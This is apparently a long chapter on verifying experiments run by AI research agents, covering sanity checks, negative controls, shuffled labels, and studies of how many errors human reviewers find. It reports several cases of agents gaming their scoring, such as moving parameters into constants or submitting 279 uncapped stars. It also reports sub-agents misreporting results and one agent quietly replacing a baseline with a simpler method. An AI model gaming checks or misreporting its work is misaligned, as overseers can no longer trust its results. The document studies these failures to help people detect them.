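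Caveats can make a false conclusion true, but they add no evidence. A checker who reads a heavily qualified paper can ask how much of the main claim is left once every caveat is applied. The AI reviews were also less useful than the overlap suggests, because they listed the fatal objections among many trivial ones. Since both papers were bad, a reviewer that rejects everything would have done equally well.

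Kirgis and colleagues found no sign that the agents had hidden or misrepresented experiments in their final papers. Subordinate agents misreported results five times, but the main agent had instructions to double-check their work and caught every case. This is a much better record than Opus 4.8's in *Into the Unknown*, where all 15 papers failed on integrity. The instruction to double-check may have helped. The two studies also used different criteria, since a careless mismatch between paper and code fails *Into the Unknown*'s integrity condition but is not a deception.

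Two cases cannot show how often agents overclaim. The graders knew that an AI had written the papers, had spent months on their own answers to the same questions, and were co-authors of the study. Kirgis and colleagues also disclose that some of the core team are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself at a runaway pace. The set-up may also have encouraged the negative conclusions, because the agents had to produce a paper and could not report failure instead. The findings do have some support, since a repeat of the detector task with GPT-5.6 Sol produced most of the same faults, and Kirgis and colleagues published the reviews so that others can judge them.

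An agent can also claim too much because it does not know what others have achieved. *Infinity Machine* (Ganesan, 2026) describes a system in which one agent chose a problem in coding theory and cited a record of 215 from a recent paper. A second agent, told to attack the first one's work, found a solution of 223 on a public leaderboard. The search ended in a tie at 223. Without the second agent, the system could have rediscovered a public solution and announced it as a new record, even if every number it reported was correct.

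### Disclosures in the agents' own notes

Ganesan's agents search for solutions to problems that a program can score. Four times, agents raised their scores by exploiting a weakness in the scoring, usually within one round of work.

In one task, agents had to build the smallest network that could add two ten-digit numbers, with size measured by the count of adjustable numbers. They moved four of the five adjustable numbers into the program as fixed constants, which reduced the count to one. In another task, agents searched for planets by looking for dips in the light of stars. One agent noticed that the scoring program put no limit on the credit for stars with only one or two dips, and submitted 279 such stars. Earlier in the same search, agents had claimed dips of 500% to 1,200%, although a star cannot lose more than 100% of its light. In the fourth case, a generous rule for partial credit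 gave an unconfirmed quantum code a higher score than a confirmed one.

In two of the four cases, the agents disclosed the exploit themselves before Ganesan found it in the scores. The agent with the 279 stars had written in its notebook that the extra credit lay in events without a cap. The agents with the adding network listed the constants as a risk in their final message when asked what a reviewer might object to. A checker can ask any agent the same question with almost no effort, and Ganesan recommends reading the notebooks as an easy way to detect such exploits. Four cases are too few to estimate a disclosure rate. Ganesan also did not search the traces systematically, so agents may have exploited the scoring in other runs without leaving a sign in either the notes or the scores.

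## Sanity checks, negative controls and known-answer tests

An agent's notes reveal only the faults the agent wrote down. A checker can find others without reading every line of code by running the code on a case where the correct result is known beforehand. In a known-answer test, the code should reproduce that result. In a negative control, the checker changes the experiment so that the effect should vanish, and any effect that remains signals a fault. Researchers call both sanity checks.

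### Two tests that take minutes

A network that has learned nothing should treat all possible answers as about equally likely. With $C$ possible answers, each gets a probability of about $1/C$, so the usual loss starts near

$$L_0=-\ln\frac{1}{C}=\ln C$$

An untrained model's loss should start near 2.3 for ten classes of image, and near 10.8 for a language model that chooses among 50,000 tokens. A much higher loss usually means that the starting weights make the model confident in wrong answers. A much lower loss is more worrying, because the code may have loaded a trained model by mistake or may be counting the padding in short texts as perfectly predicted. If half the positions are padding, the language model's loss starts at 5.4 instead of 10.8.

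This test misses faults that matter only once the model has learned something, such as the averaging error in gradient accumulation. An untrained model has about the same loss on every token, so the average comes out right however the code weights the tokens.

Another quick test is to train on the same few examples, say 16, over and over. Almost any network can memorise 16 examples, so the loss should fall nearly to zero. If it doesn't, the gradient may not be reaching part of the network, or the code may be changing the labels between passes. The checker should keep the settings of the real run, including how it splits each update into small batches. The DeepSpeed bug dropped every small batch after the first in each update, so it would not have shown with all 16 examples in one small batch. With the examples split into four small batches, the model would have memorised the first four examples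 and still got many of the other twelve wrong.

Networks can memorise wrong labels too, so this test misses mislabelled data. It also misses leakage and every fault in the evaluation.

### What makes a negative control valid

The theory of negative controls comes from epidemiology, where researchers often compare people who took a treatment with people who did not. The groups may differ in other ways, such as how careful they are about their health. In 2010, Marc Lipsitch and colleagues proposed repeating the analysis with an outcome that the treatment cannot affect, or with a treatment that cannot affect the outcome. The substitute outcome or treatment must have no causal link with the variable it is paired with, and the suspected bias must act on it just as it acts on the real comparison. Any association the analysis still finds is then due to bias.

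*Sensitivity analysis for causality in observational studies for regulatory science* gives an example from research on COVID-19 vaccines among US veterans. The vaccines cannot affect infections in the first ten days after vaccination, so an analysis that shows an effect in those days must be biased.

A negative control can detect a bias only if that bias would affect the control too, which is easy to overlook. *Long COVID after breakthrough SARS-CoV-2 infection* used several negative controls, including ingrown toenails as an outcome. It also compared about 605,000 flu vaccinations given on odd-numbered dates with 571,000 given on even-numbered dates. A difference between the two groups would have revealed a fault in the data or the analysis. But careful people are no more likely to get vaccinated on an odd date than an even one, so this control could not detect a bias caused by carefulness.

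*Negative controls*, a paper on the method's limits, warns that a control can pass because two opposing biases cancel out, or fail because of measurement error rather than the bias the researcher suspected. *Negative controls and how to use them* therefore advises researchers to state the source and expected direction of the bias beforehand.

For a machine learning experiment, the two conditions mean that a control should remove the real effect and leave the suspected fault in place.

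### Shuffled labels and a 3% error rate

Hastie, Tibshirani and Friedman show how much this matters with an example in their textbook *The Elements of Statistical Learning*. There are 50 cases in two equal classes, and each case has 5,000 random measurements unrelated to its class, so no method can do better than guessing and the true error rate is 50%. A researcher uses all 50 cases to pick the 100 measurements that correlate best with the class, then estimates the error by cross-validation, which means splitting the cases into, say, ten parts, training on nine, testing on the tenth, and rotating until each part has been the test set once. The estimated error is about 3%.

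This is the mistake from the earlier coin-flip example, choosing inputs before splitting the data, and a rough calculation shows why it inflates accuracy so much. With 50 cases, chance alone gives about 100 of the 5,000 measurements a correlation with the class stronger than 0.33, positive or negative. Each of these predicts the right class for about 65% of the cases, including those in the test part, because all 50 cases were used to choose the measurements. A majority vote among 100 such measurements is right more than 99% of the time. The textbook's classifier, which copies the class of the most similar case, does slightly worse.

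The correct procedure is to choose the 100 measurements again in each round, using only the 45 training cases. The estimated error then returns to about 50%.

Shuffling the labels can reveal a fault even when the checker doesn't know where it is. The checker randomly reassigns the 50 class labels among the cases and reruns everything, starting with the choice of measurements. The error should be about 50%, because nothing can predict random labels. Here it is about 3% again, so the pipeline must leak. The selection step has found another 100 measurements that happen to fit the new labels.

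Suppose the checker keeps the original 100 measurements and shuffles the labels just before cross-validation. Those measurements fit the old labels but not the new ones, so the error rises to about 50%, as it would in a sound pipeline. This control can't reveal the fault because shuffling at that stage removes it along with the effect.

It can even make the false result look stronger. Researchers often turn shuffling into a p-value by counting how many shuffled runs do as well as the real one:

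$$p=\frac{1+\text{number of shuffled runs with an error as low as the real one}}{1+\text{number of shuffled runs}}$$

If the checker shuffles 99 times after selection, almost no run will match the 3%, so $p=0.01$, which looks like good evidence of a pattern even though the data are pure noise. If the checker instead reruns the whole pipeline on each of 99 shuffles, about half the runs will match the 3%, and $p$ will be around 0.5.

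This happens with real data too. *Overfitting to Predictors and External Validation*, a textbook chapter, describes a reanalysis by Ambroise and McLachlan (2002) of studies with fewer than 100 samples and thousands of predictors. Selecting predictors outside cross-validation gave error rates close to zero, while samples held out from the start gave rates 15 to 20 points higher. In one case the estimated error was still zero after they scrambled the labels. *A Case Study*, from the same book, describes a researcher with 150 samples and about 10,000 predictors who wanted 80% accuracy but got just under 60% at best from the initial search. The book uses the project to warn against combining selection and cross-validation wrongly, a mistake that a disappointing first result can easily tempt a researcher to make.

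Shuffling the labels misses some leaks. If a model predicts high blood pressure and its inputs include drugs for that condition, shuffling breaks the link between the drugs and the diagnosis, so the score falls to chance and the pipeline passes. Shuffling also can't detect harm from steps that ignore the labels. The textbook by Hastie and colleagues allows one such step before the data is split, keeping the predictors that vary most, but *On the cross-validation bias due to unsupervised preprocessing* (2019) disputes that this is safe. A shuffle test can't settle the question, because shuffled labels have no relation to the inputs and the error would be about 50% whether or not the step is safe.

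A random-label test can also miss records that appear in both the training and test sets. If every row gets its own random label, the copies no longer share a label, so memorising the training copy doesn't help with the test copy. To catch these duplicates, the checker should give all copies of a record the same random label. In the workshop paper on arithmetic, this would mean giving each distinct expression a random answer. The network could then beat guessing on the supposedly unseen expressions only if it had seen them in training.

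### Blank inputs and missing causes

A checker can also replace every input with noise or with the same constant, leave the labels unchanged, and train and test as usual. The model then can't do better than giving the most common answer every time. If 70% of the X-rays in a test set show healthy lungs, accuracy should be no higher than about 70%. A score of 85% would mean that the answers reach the model by another route, such as the file names or the order of the examples. This test can't detect a leak inside the inputs, such as the blood-pressure drugs, because blanking the inputs removes the leak too.

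Removing only the part that is supposed to matter can be more informative. If a model still detects pneumonia after the checker blacks out the lungs, it must be using something else in the picture, perhaps a mark that one hospital puts on its images.

To test a new method in the same way, the checker switches off the new component, leaves everything else unchanged, and expects the gain to vanish. In the workshop paper, setting the penalty's weight $\lambda$ to zero should reproduce the plain network's result exactly if the seed is the same. Any difference would mean that the two programs differ in some other way. This test would not have caught the misplaced penalty, though, because a penalty on the wrong quantity also disappears at $\lambda=0$. Even if the gain vanishes, the stated explanation may be wrong, because removing a component often also reduces the model's size or computing time.

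### Saliency maps that barely depended on the model

A saliency map highlights the parts of an image that supposedly mattered most to a model's decision. Researchers often judged these maps by eye, so a map that outlined the bird in a picture seemed like a good explanation.

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, ran two negative controls. In one, they replaced a model's learned weights with random ones, layer by layer, until none remained. In the other, they trained a model on shuffled labels until it had memorised more than 95% of them. A map that explains what a model has learned should change greatly in both cases. Gradients and GradCAM, two simple methods, passed. The maps from Guided BackProp and Guided GradCAM hardly changed when the weights were random, and they resembled the output of an edge detector, a program that traces outlines without using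 a model.

Results for another method, integrated gradients, show that judging by eye is unreliable. Its maps still showed the bird after several layers were randomized, but the ranking of pixels from most negative to most positive had almost no relation to the original.

Inventors of new methods now run the test on their own work, as *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) does. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) challenged the original results using images with two objects, only one of which determined the label, so the correct map was clear. On these images Guided BackProp passed too, and its maps highlighted the right object. The original verdict therefore depended partly on the choice of images, since maps for a trained and a random model may both outline the object if a picture contains only one. Adebayo and colleagues did show that a sensible-looking map is poor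 evidence, but their test can't rank the methods for every kind of image.

### Probes that learned the task themselves

Language models represent each word as a list of numbers. To find out what information those numbers contain, researchers train a small program, called a probe, to predict something from them, such as whether a word is a noun or a verb. High accuracy may mean that the model has encoded grammar, but it may also mean that the probe has memorised the correct answer for each word during training.

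Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag from the same 45 categories. The word kept that tag wherever it appeared, so a probe could succeed only by memorising. They defined selectivity as the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on this control:

| Probe on the first layer of the model ELMo | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
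|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Small neural network | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |

The two probes look equally good without the control, but the control showed that the neural network could learn almost any assignment of tags to words, so its accuracy is weak evidence about ELMo. The control also reversed a comparison between layers. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on the first layer than on the second (97.2% against 96.6%) but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). The first layer's higher accuracy may only mean that it makes individual words easier to identify.

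Later papers accepted the need for a control but disagreed about its design. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) argues that the random task is too unlike language. "Love" can be a noun or a verb in English, but in the control it always has the same tag, so pure memorisation is the best strategy. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) proposes a measure based on description length that needs less tuning of the probe. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), the control contradicted a comparison with untrained models. The comparison had suggested that a new kind of probe was the most selective of those tested, but the probe scored 74.5% on the control's random tags, which made it look like the least selective.

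A control also has to test for the shortcut that the checker suspects. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes to predict whether a model's internal states will help it solve a task. States from early in the reasoning help more often, so a probe could score well just by recognising a state's position. The study therefore shuffles the labels only among states at the same position. Its probes still beat this control by an average of 0.26 to 0.28 AUC (guessing scores 0.5), so they detect more than position.

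### Random rewards that improved maths scores

When researchers use reinforcement learning to improve a model's mathematics, a program rewards correct answers. One negative control is to assign the rewards at random. The rewards then contain no information about which answers are correct, so the improvement should disappear.

Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, ran this control on Qwen2.5-Math-7B. Its score on MATH-500, a set of 500 problems, rose by 21.4 points with random rewards and by 29.1 with correct ones. Rewarding only wrong answers raised it by 24.1 points. Llama and OLMo models mostly stayed flat or got worse with such rewards. Many papers had tested new reward schemes only on Qwen models, so almost any reward might have produced their gains. Shao and colleagues tried two of those schemes on other models and often found no gain.

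Shao and colleagues noticed that Qwen2.5-Math-7B often reasons by writing computer code, even though it can't run the code. Its answers were right 60.9% of the time with code and 28.0% without. Training with random rewards raised the share of answers with code from 65% to about 90%. If both accuracies had stayed the same, that shift would have added about 8 points ($0.25\times 32.9$), so it explains less than half of the gain in accuracy. Shao and colleagues propose that the training method's limit on how far each update can go tends to strengthen whatever the model already does often.

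Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, suspected that Qwen2.5-Math-7B had already seen the test. They gave it only the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, withholding information it would normally need to find the answer. It still completed 54.6% of the problems word for word and answered 53.6% correctly, compared with 3.8% and 2.4% for Llama3.1-8B. On a newer benchmark, Qwen's figures fell to 0% and 2%. They then generated new arithmetic problems, on which training gave steady gains only when the rewards were correct.

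Some of the gain on MATH-500 may not have come from learning. Chandak and colleagues compared the starting scores in seven papers, including *Spurious Rewards*, with published ones. Wu and colleagues also found that much of the apparent improvement only brought the model up to the score it already had without the chat format.

Contamination explains the Qwen results on MATH-500 well, but it can't explain all the gains from random rewards. Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, report such gains in Llama models too, and argue that the limit on updates does not cause them. Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, found gains with OLMo on newly generated problems. They also replaced the questions with random tokens. When the prompt still included an instruction to solve a maths problem, accuracy rose from 20.5% to as much as 68.5%. Without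 the instruction, it stayed between 14.5% and 23%.

The 68.5% comes from the best of 32 runs, and the best run can be far from typical. In another experiment by Mao and colleagues, the best of 16 runs rose from 13.5% to 80%, while the average gain was 4.5 points. This helps reconcile their results with those of Wu and colleagues, who called training with random rewards unstable and found no reliable gain. Random rewards seem to help some models in some runs.

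Shao and colleagues concluded that researchers should test reward schemes on several model families, and Wu and colleagues concluded that these tests should also use uncontaminated benchmarks. The control, a reward assigned by coin flip, carries no information, but training on it still changes the model, and those changes can raise its score.

### Planted effects, published scores and second programs

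To test whether an experiment can find a real effect, a checker can plant one of known size in the data. Negative controls can't show this, because a program that always reports "no effect" would pass them all. Suppose an agent's code compares two groups of patients. The checker splits the patients at random, adds 5 points to the outcome of everyone in one group, and runs the code. The estimate should be 5, give or take its standard error. An estimate of 2.5 might mean that the code fails to match half the patients with their outcomes.

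Epidemiologists also use well-established real effects. *Long COVID after breakthrough SARS-CoV-2 infection* checked that its analysis reproduced the known link between fatigue and infection in unvaccinated people. But as *Machine learning for improving high-dimensional proxy confounder adjustment in healthcare database studies* notes, the size of a known effect is rarely certain. A planted effect avoids that problem because the checker chooses its size.

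Planting a known effect matters most when the claim is that something does not work. The agent in the study by Kirgis and colleagues gave up on six approaches to detecting unfamiliar data. If it had first tried its evaluation on an artificial detector that was right 60% of the time, it would have seen that its tests usually missed such a detector. A planted effect only checks whether the code can find effects of the form the checker chose. Code that recovers a constant 5-point effect may still miss one confined to older patients, and planting an effect does not remove any bias already in the data.

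A published baseline score can serve as a known answer. The checker runs the old method through the new experiment's code and compares the score with the published one, allowing for random variation. A lower score can point to a faulty prompt, poor tuning or a broken scoring program. It can also reveal that the agent replaced the baseline with a simpler method. In the study by Trehan and Chopra, an agent hit an error while rebuilding a baseline called Dreamer and simplified the method step by step instead of finding the cause. A matching score doesn't rule out faults that affect only the new method, and it offers no reassurance if the published score itself depended on leaked data.

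The most thorough test is to have someone reimplement the experiment from its description, without seeing the original code. Both programs should give the same result on the same data. If the results differ, one program has a bug or the description leaves something out, and comparing intermediate values shows where the programs diverge. Limozin and colleagues could confirm their fix for the DeepSpeed bug because an independently written library gave almost the same score.

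Two programs can agree and both be wrong if they use the same contaminated data, faulty library or mistaken formula. An agent can easily write a second version of a program, but two copies of one model are hardly independent. Trehan and Chopra found that their agents kept using popular libraries and methods even when told to use others, so two agents may well choose the same substitute. Agreement with a version written by a different model or a person is better evidence.

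### Agents that write and pass their own tests

An agent can write all of these tests itself, and often will if asked, but it writes them with the same understanding of the task that it used to write the code, so the tests can repeat the code's mistakes. An agent that selects its inputs before splitting the data may well shuffle the labels after selection, and then report that its pipeline passed. In *Into the Unknown*, Claude Fable 5 did something similar when it checked its finished runs against a list that already lacked four of them.

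Tests written by language models can also reject correct work. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of automatic checking, cite a study in which 61.9% of the tests that language models wrote for code repairs were defective and rejected the correct repair. An agent that trusts such a test may break correct code.

A fixed test that the agent knows in advance has another weakness, because the agent can keep revising until it passes. In a reinforcement learning experiment that Gupta and Joshi describe, a faulty scoring program rewarded wrong answers if they contained the word "python". Training on that reward cut the model's real accuracy from 85.6% to 0.6%. An agent that edits its code until a known test passes is under similar but milder pressure, even if it intends no deception.

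For both reasons, the checker should choose at least some of the controls after reading the claim. The claim also determines which controls are useful. If an agent concludes that a penalty improves generalisation, the checker can consider what else could have raised the score, then remove the penalty and leave that other cause in place. Choosing the within-position shuffle for probes required knowing that position was the likely shortcut.

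This is compatible with the advice to fix an analysis before seeing the data, as long as the checker writes down the expected result, and how much the actual result may differ from it, before running the control. Otherwise a hostile checker can keep running controls until one fails by chance.

### Which tests to run first

The best order depends on what a full run costs and on the claim. For a typical claim that a new method beats an old one, this order puts the cheap and revealing tests first:

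1. Compare the reported baseline with published scores. This takes minutes and no computing, and it was enough to cast doubt on most of the seven papers that Chandak and colleagues examined.
2. Look at the loss before training, and train on a single batch. These cost almost nothing, but they mainly catch crude faults in the training code.
3. Switch the new component off and confirm that the code reproduces the baseline. With the same seed, one short run is enough.
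4. Shuffle the labels and rerun the whole pipeline, then do the same with blank inputs. Each costs a full run, though a smaller model will often do. A few shuffles can expose a large leak like the one in the textbook example, while a leak worth two points may take dozens.
5. Replace the supposed cause with something useless, as in the random-reward experiment, and try more than one family of model. This needs several seeds for each version, because the checker is comparing two noisy scores.
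6. Plant an effect of known size. If the claim is that something does not work, this should come first.
7. Commission an independent second version. It costs the most and can catch faults that nobody thought to test for, so it suits results on which other people will build.

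## How many errors human checkers find

All of these tests depend on a person suspecting a fault and choosing a test that would expose it. Researchers measure how well people find faults by inserting some on purpose, called seeded errors, and recording the share that each checker reports, called the detection rate. Most of these studies used medical papers or spreadsheets, so they are only indirect evidence about how well people check machine learning experiments.

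### Nine major errors, about three found

The largest of these trials took place at the *BMJ*, a general medical journal. Schroter, Black and colleagues (2008), in *What errors do peer reviewers detect, and does training improve their ability to detect them?*, analysed reviews by 607 of the journal's reviewers, who received the same three papers over several months. Each paper described a real randomised trial, an experiment that assigns people to treatments by chance, and the team had added nine major and five minor errors to it. On average, reviewers found 2.58 of the nine major errors in the first paper, 2.71 in the second and 3.0 in the third, or about 30%. (In 2026, researchers repeated the test with language models, which a later section covers.)

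Reviewers varied widely in how many major errors they found. *Keep calm and carry on*, an article on peer review and predatory publishers, gives a standard deviation of 1.9 for the first paper, so finding one major error was about as common as finding four. Reviewers most often noticed biased randomisation, a flaw in how the trial assigned people to treatments. More than 60% of those who recommended rejection mentioned it, but fewer than 40% of the others did.

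The trial also tested training. An earlier report, *Effects of training on quality of peer review* (Schroter, Black and colleagues, 2004), explains that one group attended a one-day workshop, another received a self-teaching package by post, and a control group got neither. Two to three months later, the package group found on average 3.14 major errors in the second paper, the workshop group 2.96 and the control group 2.13. On the third paper, about six months after the training, the package group found 3.37, the workshop group 3.18 and the control group 2.71. These differences were no longer significant after adjustment for earlier performance and multiple testing. Most participants had expected the training to improve their reviews.

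*What are the benefits of training peer reviewers?* (2023), a review of ten trials by the medical-evidence organisation Cochrane, found that trained reviewers caught about half an error more than untrained ones (3.25 of nine, compared with 2.7). But this estimate comes from one trial with 418 reviewers, whose data evidently come from the third paper of the *BMJ* trial, so it doesn't independently confirm that trial's result.

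Two smaller experiments from 1998 gave similar detection rates. Godlee and colleagues added eight weaknesses to an accepted paper and received 221 reviews, which mentioned two on average. Neither hiding the authors' names nor requiring reviewers to sign their reports made a significant difference. Baxt and colleagues sent reviewers an invented report of a migraine drug trial with ten major errors. Reviewers who recommended rejection found 39% of the errors, those who asked for revisions found 30%, and those who recommended acceptance found 17%. About two thirds of all reviewers failed to notice that the results did not support the conclusions.

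The main weakness of the *BMJ* trial is that nobody told the reviewers to list every error, so some may have stopped once they had enough to reject the paper. Trisha Greenhalgh, a professor of primary care at Oxford, stopped early in this way in an earlier *BMJ* experiment with eight planted errors, apparently the one by Godlee and colleagues. In a letter to *Times Higher Education*, Greenhalgh recalls listing three fatal flaws and offering the editors a fuller review, which they never requested. Greenhalgh objects that such experiments treat reviewing as a technical hunt for errors when much of it is interpretation and judgement.

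Early stopping can't explain all the missed errors, because reviewers who saw no reason to reject a paper had no reason to stop early, yet they reported fewer errors than the others. On the second paper, 24% of the control group did not recommend rejection, although Schroter and colleagues thought the papers were poor enough to reject. The averages for the later papers may be too high for reviewers in general, because those who dropped out after the first paper had found fewer errors in it than those who stayed (2.11 against 2.67).

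A reviewer can reject a paper for one fatal flaw, but a partial list of errors is less useful when the researcher is an agent. The agent can fix the errors a checker reports and return an hour later with a version that still contains the others.

### When the checker can see the working

Journal reviewers seldom see the data or the code. The commentary *(Errors in statistical tests)3* (2008) points out that they therefore can't check the most important parts of an analysis. A paper may look normal even if a mistake has turned a 7% increase in risk into a 70% increase.

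Spreadsheets are closer to program code, because the checker can read every formula. In *Applying Code Inspection to Spreadsheet Testing*, Panko (1999) had 60 students inspect a spreadsheet with eight seeded errors, using a method adapted from the software industry. Working alone, they found 63% of the errors. When they inspected it again in groups of three, they found 83%, according to *Sarbanes-Oxley* (2008), a paper on spreadsheet controls in companies.

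A group of three might have been expected to do better than that. If all eight errors were equally hard and the students missed them independently, three students would miss only $0.37^3$ of them, or 5%. The likely reason for the shortfall is that the students tended to miss the same errors. Suppose each student has a 96% chance of finding each of four easy errors and a 30% chance of finding each of four hard ones. The average for one student is 63%, and three students together would find

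$$\frac{(1-0.04^3)+(1-0.70^3)}{2}\approx 0.83$$

Almost all the improvement in this example comes from the hard errors, where the detection rate rises from 30% to 66%. *Thinking is Bad* (2008), which applies research on human error to spreadsheets, reports the same pattern in Panko's experiment.

*An Empirical Study of End-User Behaviour in Spreadsheet Error Detection & Correction* (2008) notes that Panko's groups gained only by pooling errors that their members had already found. In its own experiment, people worked alone, and the researchers calculated that every possible group of three would have corrected, on average, 81% of the errors by sharing results. Three checkers who work separately and then compare lists may therefore do as well as three who inspect together.

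Professional programmers also miss errors. *What We Don't Know About Spreadsheet Errors Today* (2016) reports that a team typically finds 60% to 80% of the errors in a piece of software, and one person only 20% to 40%. The figure for one person is an extrapolation, because formal code inspections always use teams. *Thinking is Bad* gives a higher figure for one person, 50% to 60%.

These experiments differ in too many ways to show that seeing the working doubles the detection rate from 30% to 60%. Panko's students knew they were looking for errors, and they spent around 45 minutes on a spreadsheet with only about 20 different formulas. Journal reviewers had to judge a whole paper and had other things to comment on. The errors were also of different kinds. Even under their favourable conditions, the students missed more than a third of the errors, and they did worse on longer formulas.

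### Two committees, the same papers

The best-known experiments on reviewing in machine learning measured how often reviewers agreed, not how many errors they found. In 2014 and 2021, NeurIPS, one of the field's main conferences, had two committees judge the same papers independently. Kirgis and colleagues cite these experiments to explain why they did not rely on ordinary peer review. They report that the committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions. About half of the variation in scores was subjective, and a second round of reviewing would have rejected about half of the accepted papers.

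These figures are consistent if each committee accepts about a quarter of the papers. Out of 1,000 papers, each would accept 250, with 125 on both lists. Each would also accept 125 that the other rejected, making 250 disagreements. If the committees had chosen at random, they would have both accepted about 62 papers and disagreed on about 375. The reviewers did better than chance, but acceptance by one committee is weak evidence that a paper is good.

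Neither experiment shows how often reviewers miss errors. The committees may have disagreed about whether a correct result was interesting, and when they agreed on a paper, both may have overlooked the same bug. NeurIPS asks reviewers to examine a paper's core arguments but does not expect them to verify every line.

### Rare errors are easier to miss

Each *BMJ* test paper had nine major errors, probably far more than a typical submission. This matters because people are more likely to miss something when it is rare, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner demonstrated it in 2005 with a simulated baggage search, in which volunteers looked for tools among pictures of other objects. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, but 30% when only 1% did. They also stopped searching sooner when tools were rare, presumably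 because they had nearly always been right to answer that there was no tool.

Some of these misses were hasty responses rather than failures to see the tool. Fleck and Mitroff (2007) found that most of the effect disappeared in a similar task when volunteers could correct their last answer. But Van Wert, Horowitz and Wolfe (2009) found that many misses remained in a harder baggage search, even with corrections allowed. Professionals also miss more targets when targets are rare. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) mixed known cases into the normal work of a breast-screening clinic, where cancer is rare. Radiologists missed 30% of the cancers there, compared with 12% when half of the cases had cancer.

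If the effect also applies to checking experiments, checkers will find a smaller share of the errors as agents improve, though fewer errors could still get through. Suppose 500 of 1,000 agent-run experiments contain a serious error, and checkers miss errors at the rates in the 2005 study. They would miss 35 of the 500. If better agents reduced the number of faulty experiments to 10, checkers would miss 3.

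The larger risk comes from the volume of research. If the better agents also ran 50 times as many experiments, 500 would again be faulty, and the checkers would miss 150 instead of 35. They would also have to examine an average of 100 experiments for each faulty one. The remaining faults may also be harder to find if developers fix the obvious ones first.

The size of the effect may differ greatly between someone who spends hours reading code and someone who spends seconds on a picture. One possible remedy is to add deliberate errors to a checker's normal work, as airports do when they show security staff images of bags with fictional weapons. This makes errors less rare and also measures the checker's detection rate.

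### What distinguishes good checkers

Journal editors can recognise good reviewers to some extent. Callaham and colleagues found that reviewers whom editors rated highly reported twice as many flaws in an invented manuscript as those with poor ratings. A reviewer's rate of recommending acceptance was a poor predictor of both their rating and the number of flaws they found.

The evidence on what makes reviewers better is mixed. *Peer Review*, an overview of the practice, cites a 2007 study by Callaham and Tercier in which no type of formal training or experience predicted the quality of reviews. Schroter and colleagues cite earlier research that linked extended training in epidemiology and statistics to better reviewing. People who choose such training may already be more careful, so the link doesn't prove that the training helped.

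Knowing the subject seems to help checkers a little. *Recommended Practices for Spreadsheet Testing* (2007) describes a 1993 experiment in which people found 56% of the errors in a spreadsheet. Qualified accountants found slightly more than business students, while experienced spreadsheet users did no better than inexperienced ones. By analogy, knowing how a particular kind of experiment goes wrong may matter more than being fluent in the programming language, but one experiment with accountants is weak evidence.

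*Thinking is Bad* also reports that people find fewer errors when they inspect faster, and recommends sessions of no more than about two hours and 200 lines of code. At that pace, each checker would need 15 sessions, or 30 hours, to read 3,000 lines of an agent's code. Few people will spend that long on an experiment the agent finished overnight, so checkers have to choose which parts to read closely.

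An explicit list of faults has the most encouraging evidence. Chauvin, Ravaud and colleagues (2019), in *Accuracy in detecting inadequate research reporting by early career peer reviewers*, recruited 119 junior researchers who had never reviewed a randomised trial. After a short online course, each assessed one paper with a tool that broke eight reporting requirements into yes-or-no questions. The tool also asked them to compare the paper's main outcome with the one in the trial's public registration, to see whether the researchers had switched it. Chauvin and colleagues compared the answers with the combined comments of the journals' own reviewers on the same papers:

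| Fault | Caught: novices with the tool | Caught: usual review | Sound items flagged: novices with the tool | Sound items flagged: usual review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incomplete reporting | 86% | 20% | 39% | 23% |
| Switched main outcome | 61% | 11% | 23% | 2% |

The comparison favours the novices, because the journals' reviewers did not have to answer each question, and Chauvin and colleagues counted their silence as approval. The novices also raised more false alarms. Still, they caught far more of the faults than experienced reviewers had mentioned, even though they were supposed to spend at most 30 minutes on a paper. Most of the questions were about missing information rather than wrong results. A list may help most with omissions, since people find them hard to notice, as *Recommended Practices for Spreadsheet Testing* points out. The four planned runs that Claude Fable 5 never started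 are an example.

Reminding people that a list exists may not be enough. Cochrane found that emails asking reviewers to check reporting requirements probably had little or no effect on how complete the reporting was. Requiring checkers to answer each question makes it harder to skip one, but a list won't help them find a fault that nobody thought to include.

The result also affects how carefully people look for errors. EASE's *Positive-outcome bias in peer review* (2010) summarises a 2010 trial by Emerson and colleagues in which 210 reviewers for two medical journals received one of two versions of a paper. The versions differed only in whether the main finding was positive or showed no difference between treatments. Reviewers found more errors in the no-difference version and rated the methods higher in the positive one. These reviewers had no stake in the treatment, unlike researchers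 who check their own method.

None of these experiments shows what share of leaks, weak baselines or silent bugs a machine learning researcher would find in an agent-run experiment. They also don't show how much access to the code or the trace, or an extra day of work, would help. The closest evidence is a small 2026 study in which reviewers with the code but no AI help found almost none of the seeded errors.

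## Learning to judge experiments without running them

Researchers have mostly learned to distrust results by producing wrong ones. A student whose model scores 97% may spend two days tracing the score to copied test examples, and will look for copies the next time a score seems too good. *A Visionary Look at Vibe Researching* (2026) similarly describes how someone who spends weeks rebuilding a baseline learns what can go wrong in the code, and eventually senses when a result is too clean to be real. If an agent writes and debugs the code, the student gets the result without that experience. *A Visionary Look at Vibe Researching* warns of a vicious circle in which researchers with less practice supervise agents badly, their research gets worse, and the field then relies on agents even more.

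### Bainbridge's argument about automation

Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, argued that automation in industrial plants and aircraft deprives operators of practice they still need. Designers automate the parts of a job that they know how to automate, and leave a person to watch the system and take over when it fails. That person has to know how the process behaves. People learn this by controlling the process and seeing what happens, and they forget it if they don't use it. Lectures without practice are a poor replacement. Taking over also requires more skill than normal running, because the operator has to step in when the process is behaving strangely.

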